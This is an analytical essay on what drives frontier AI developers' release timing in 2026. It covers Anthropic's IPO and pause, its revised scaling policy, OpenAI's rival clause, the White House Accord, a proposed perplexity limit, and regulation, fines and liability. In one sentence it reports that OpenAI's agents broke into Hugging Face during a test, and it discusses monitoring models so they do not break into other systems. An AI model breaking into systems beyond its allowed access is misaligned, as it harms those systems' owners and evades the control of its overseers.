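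A developer's own precautions cannot fully protect its business. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its sales, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Careful developers can therefore lose sales because of a rival's accident, which gives them a commercial reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

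The prospectus is a poor guide to the harm outsiders would suffer. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises it for including little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the document is meant to explain what could reduce the value of its shares, so harm to outsiders is relevant only if it would also cost investors money.

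### Whether public ownership adds to the pressure

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the sale price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic and the rest for existing shareholders. A private share sale raised another $26 billion.

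Investors had already reacted strongly to slower growth. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that in October some of them cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its results. The general fall in technology shares probably contributed, but the $500 billion drop was more than 200 times the highest estimate of revenue lost in a month. Managers who watch the share price may therefore fear a disappointing quarter far more than the lost sales alone justify. Many employees also hold shares or options, so they lose money when the price falls.

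Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some protection from commercial pressure to deploy quickly. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Grandhi concludes that public investors will have limited influence over decisions that put safety ahead of profit.

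thezvi is less reassured. He thinks that Anthropic played down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. He also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and regards the trust as a good governance body but not as one focused on AI safety. Anthropic's structure stops shareholders from forcing a launch. It does not stop the founders from choosing one to support the share price, which they have reason to do if they expect to sell more shares to pay for computing capacity.

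OpenAI's Sam Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company now plans to list in 2027, after seeing how investors respond to Anthropic's listing. While it is private, OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly results, but it still has to persuade investors to pay for its computing capacity. It rushed the launches of GPT-4o and o1 while private, so companies can face pressure to launch quickly before they go public.

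Amodei's conclusion was the opposite of Altman's. On the day of the listing he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He argued that the money from the sale strengthened this resolve (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A company with more cash can survive a longer delay, but Anthropic raised the money largely because it had promised to spend so much.

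Eleven days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. This was surprising given thezvi's reading of the prospectus, which was that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The pause is early evidence that a listed developer can choose to wait. But Anthropic had already collected the investors' money and had not yet reported quarterly results as a public company. Its managers will face more pressure if they have to report that customers left during the pause.

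## Company policies, agreements and laws meant to slow releases

No law required Anthropic to pause its releases in November 2026, and its own safety policy probably did not either. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped a promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

In the release-time formula, a rule can lower c, the cost of a month's delay, or raise s, the developer's share of the harm. A rule that requires all developers to take the same precautions lowers c for everyone, because a developer that waits loses fewer customers to rivals.

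### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, naming dangerous levels of capability in advance and the safeguards a model would need at each one. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the aim was to keep risk at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. As written, the promise set a minimum testing time however high c was, and breaking it would have somewhat reduced customers' and employees' trust in Anthropic.

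Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, makes the company's promise to delay depend on what competitors do. Its main commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
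| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and careless | No specific commitment |

The promise in the top row holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, and because the median lead lasts about seven weeks, it will often be able to conclude that it does not. The commitment therefore lapses when a rival is close, which is when delay costs a company the most and the commitment is most needed.

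Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. If careful companies paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gave further reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had supported a laboratory trial on biological risks, but more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strongest safeguards were also beyond any single company, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND considers impossible at present.

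Critics replied that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise, so making it depend on competitors was a drastic change. Defenders pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not follow. Both descriptions are accurate, but Anthropic also conceded that it had not yet been forced to choose between keeping the promise and falling behind when it gave the promise up.

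Anthropic said its old policy had worked in some respects. It pushed the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

*Developing AI Risk Management* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends early commitments that companies expect to revise, as they would an early version of a product. This approach makes sense for tests and safeguards, which nobody yet knows how to specify well. It works less well for a promise to stop, which is useful only if the company cannot drop it when stopping becomes expensive.

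Unlike a promise to pause whatever rivals do, a conditional promise gives rivals a reason to be careful. Under the second row of the table, a rival that demonstrates strong safeguards can expect Anthropic to match them, which is close to the reciprocity that supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Anthropic would need good evidence about rivals' unreleased models, and it admits it will often lack enough information.

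In April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That wording, which is still in the July version, commits the company to very little. The November pause suggests that Anthropic meant it, at least on that occasion.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

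OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can download an equally capable model without filters, a filter on ChatGPT will stop few determined attackers. The clause makes it easier for OpenAI to compete with a careless rival, so a long delay is less likely.

Fortune reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. One problem is that each company would assess only its own contribution to the risk. If five companies relaxed their safeguards in turn and each added 2 per cent to the existing risk, each could reasonably call its own increase too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk by about 10 per cent.

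OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Two companies that both followed this condition could not push each other to lower their safeguards, but a third that ignored it could still lead both to lower theirs to just above its own level.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without a formal adjustment. Its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model, considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge changes publicly applies to formal adjustments, so outsiders may not learn how much weight the group gave to a competitor's release.

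OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had any model at the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later it rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, in an announcement that linked to the 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards, but it seems to have released the model under the version it had expected to update first.

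### Amodei's essay and competition law

In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down together. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the appeal, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Altman pledged to put outside evaluators in OpenAI's development teams. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework, but gave no details.

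Evaluators could help rivals restrain each other by making internal progress visible, but only if they are allowed to tell somebody outside the company what they see. They do not directly change what a developer loses by waiting or what it pays after an accident. The executives' firm pledges were about evaluators. On speed, they offered only support in principle, which required them to give up nothing. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, dismissed Amodei's plan as unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI.

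An agreement between developers to slow releases might also be illegal. US competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit supply, because customers usually end up paying more. If three leading developers agreed to hold back their best models for six months, each could keep charging high prices for its existing ones without fear that the others would undercut it. InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output. Amodei asked the US government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thought none was necessary.

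They may have had different agreements in mind. Sharing test methods or accident reports is much easier to defend than fixing release dates. A company can also publish conditions for its own releases, as Anthropic did in its scaling policy, without making an agreement with a rival. Coordinated delay would reduce c the most, but it carries the most legal risk, and even a small chance of prosecution may discourage executives from discussing it.

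### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company will:

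1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The agreement has no legal penalties, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor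 or testing method, so one company's audit could be far more demanding than another's.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company still has as much to gain from releasing first. Its main effect on the incentive may be indirect. If an auditor warns a board committee about a fault and the company releases the model anyway, anyone the model harms will have a stronger case in court. Written warnings therefore raise s, but only if the auditor looks hard enough to find the fault and a court can obtain the report.

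Board oversight alone is a weak safeguard. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee when, by some employees' accounts, Altman released o1 over his teams' objections. Two committee members defended the release.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step. Competitors accepted outside audits in writing, and the text mentions that governments might later turn the commitments into law. A law that made the audits compulsory and set a common standard would be harder for a company under pressure to reinterpret.

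### A common limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until researchers could better understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of N places in a text it has not seen before, then

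loss = −(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* give the losses OpenAI published, measured on its own private code. The middle column converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

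| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have been sure in advance which abilities would appear at which level of prediction. He expects AI to speed up its own development as soon as 2027, and to advance faster than monitoring improves.

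The proposed limit on pre-training would change what rivals are allowed to do. It would also apply earlier than most of the alternatives, before developers had paid for the most expensive stage.

Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses in the measure. Companies use different data, so their figures are not comparable. Extended reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. This is a serious gap because many recent gains have come from post-training and longer reasoning. A developer could stay within the limit and still build much more dangerous agents. He therefore proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. A shared test would also need text that no company had trained on, and someone to keep that text secret.

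OpenAI's chief scientist urged industry limits on AI development but did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it.

A common limit would disadvantage the leader most, because everyone else could catch up while it waited. OpenAI's proposal would therefore involve a real sacrifice if it has the best pre-trained model, but might hold a rival back if it does not. OpenAI published its own figures, even though they help competitors judge its progress, but outsiders would also need the competitors' figures to know who leads.

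OpenAI repeated the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its pause. OpenAI argued that shared standards were necessary to keep more careful companies from falling behind. It complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and said that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI benefits from this complaint, but the same problem led Anthropic to weaken its scaling policy.

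### Laws and the size of their fines

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act also requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine such a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

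Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 was about $138 million. That would have been 2.4 per cent of its monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was $5.65 billion, and less than half of the $0.3 billion in profit that a month's delay might cost even if only a tenth of buyers left.

| Law | Largest fine for Anthropic | Time it took to earn that much in the third quarter of 2026 |
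|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $138 million | 18 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |

The EU figure is so low partly because it depends on the previous year's sales, and Anthropic has grown extremely fast. For a company with steady revenue, the maximum fine is about 11 days' sales. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, the largest fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion, which could exceed the profit the company would lose by delaying a model for a month.

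Besides fining a developer, the Commission can require it to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Losing a market for months would usually cost far more than $138 million. California's DMV carried out a similar threat against Cruise, and a company has to take such a threat seriously if it believes the regulator will act.

The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fines are trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, so any effect on release dates must come mostly from the information developers disclose. Customers can avoid a supplier that reports many accidents, and victims can use the reports in court, so developers would bear more of the harm their systems cause. Prompt reports would also make it easier to learn from how the systems perform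 in use.

Legal requirements to publish a safety policy may discourage companies from writing ambitious ones, since they have little reason to promise more than the minimum in a document that a regulator can enforce. Anthropic meets these requirements in a separate compliance framework and keeps its scaling policy voluntary. OpenAI has likewise published a governance framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework covers internal practices that go beyond the law.

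Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which make it harder for a company to publish a good policy and ignore it. Whether an audit slows a release depends on its timing and consequences. If auditors report once a year, a company may launch and replace several leading models between reports. An auditor who must approve a model before launch has much more influence, but the developer then has a reason to hire a lenient auditor. Boeing's authorized representatives, who worked for the company they checked, did not pass on a crucial test result to the regulator.

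### Liability

Liability law can affect release decisions without an agency deciding how long a company should test. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that US courts can already hold AI developers responsible for harm under ordinary common law. He proposes adding disclosure duties for large developers and barring several kinds of state AI law for three years so that politicians can learn more before they decide.

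His approach avoids writing detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, but delay and uncertainty weaken it. With the invented numbers used for the release-time formula, a developer gains from testing only if it expects to bear more than 25 per cent of the damage. Suppose the law makes the developer responsible for all the damage, but it expects only a 30 per cent chance of being held liable in court and would pay five years later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, its effective share is about 19 per cent, so it releases the model without further tests.

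Clearer liability rules would make developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause, as would requiring them to buy insurance before a launch. Insurers charge for risk in advance, while managers are still deciding whether to release. But insurers would need some way to estimate that risk, which is difficult given the poor state of AI testing.

### Approval before release

The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been working with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on another bill, which would let the Commerce Secretary test models before release. InfoCom reports that OpenAI apparently supports both. Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and The Straits Times reports that he may clash with the Democrats who won control of Congress in November.

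A compulsory test would delay competitors too, as drug approval does, but giving the decision to a regulator does not remove time pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs since 1992. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a severe warning later. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Reviewers short of time may have approved some drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

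AI regulators would probably face stronger pressure. Each day of review uses up 2 per cent of a developer's seven-week lead, and a government agency may have few staff who can test the newest models. Without a deadline, a staff shortage could delay a useful model for months, but a deadline may lead examiners to approve a model they do not yet understand. More staff and access to the model during training would help with both problems.

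Requiring approval before sale would also not cover harm from internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before any regulator would have had to approve a product.

### Who gains from the rules

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, suspects that the leading companies want stricter safety rules partly to keep their lead. They could write standards that suit their own methods and leave everyone else to catch up. The cost of compliance makes his concern reasonable. A $10 million audit would take a tenth of a company's revenue if it earned $100 million a year, while Anthropic earned $10 million in under two hours in the third quarter.

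*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for exempting small companies and regulating large developers as organisations, instead of regulating particular models or uses. Financial regulators already supervise companies as organisations because financial products change quickly. A threshold based on a model's computing power soon goes out of date, and rules for every use of AI would burden the businesses that adopt it.

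Such an exemption spares small companies the paperwork but does not address the other part of Gomez's objection, which was about who writes the standards. A company below the threshold could still distil a dangerous model from a larger one or publish weights that nobody can withdraw. Regulators could review the exemption when smaller developers approach the frontier, though a company just below the threshold would then have a reason to stay there.

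Rules that delay every company also delay the benefits of new models, because no competitor can supply them in the meantime. According to OpenAI's figures, an agreement to stop at a loss of 0.8 would have postponed some of the cyber capabilities behind the past year's incidents, but also the mathematical results that came at 0.76. Unlike a general limit, restricted access can separate the two, at least roughly, because a developer can sell a model for mathematics while blocking requests for exploits.

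Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks it would let China take the lead, and his adviser David Sacks agrees. American laws and the White House Accord do not bind Chinese developers that operate only in China. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up a third or more of such a gap, and a pause of half a year could close it.

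How quickly the gap would close is less certain, because followers learn from the leader's releases and train on its outputs. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. But a company that stops selling models can still train new ones in private, which would preserve its lead without slowing the race much. The objection is strongest against a long American halt to training, and weak against audits, incident reports or a few more weeks of tests. The EU's rules avoid part of the problem because they cover any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it is based.
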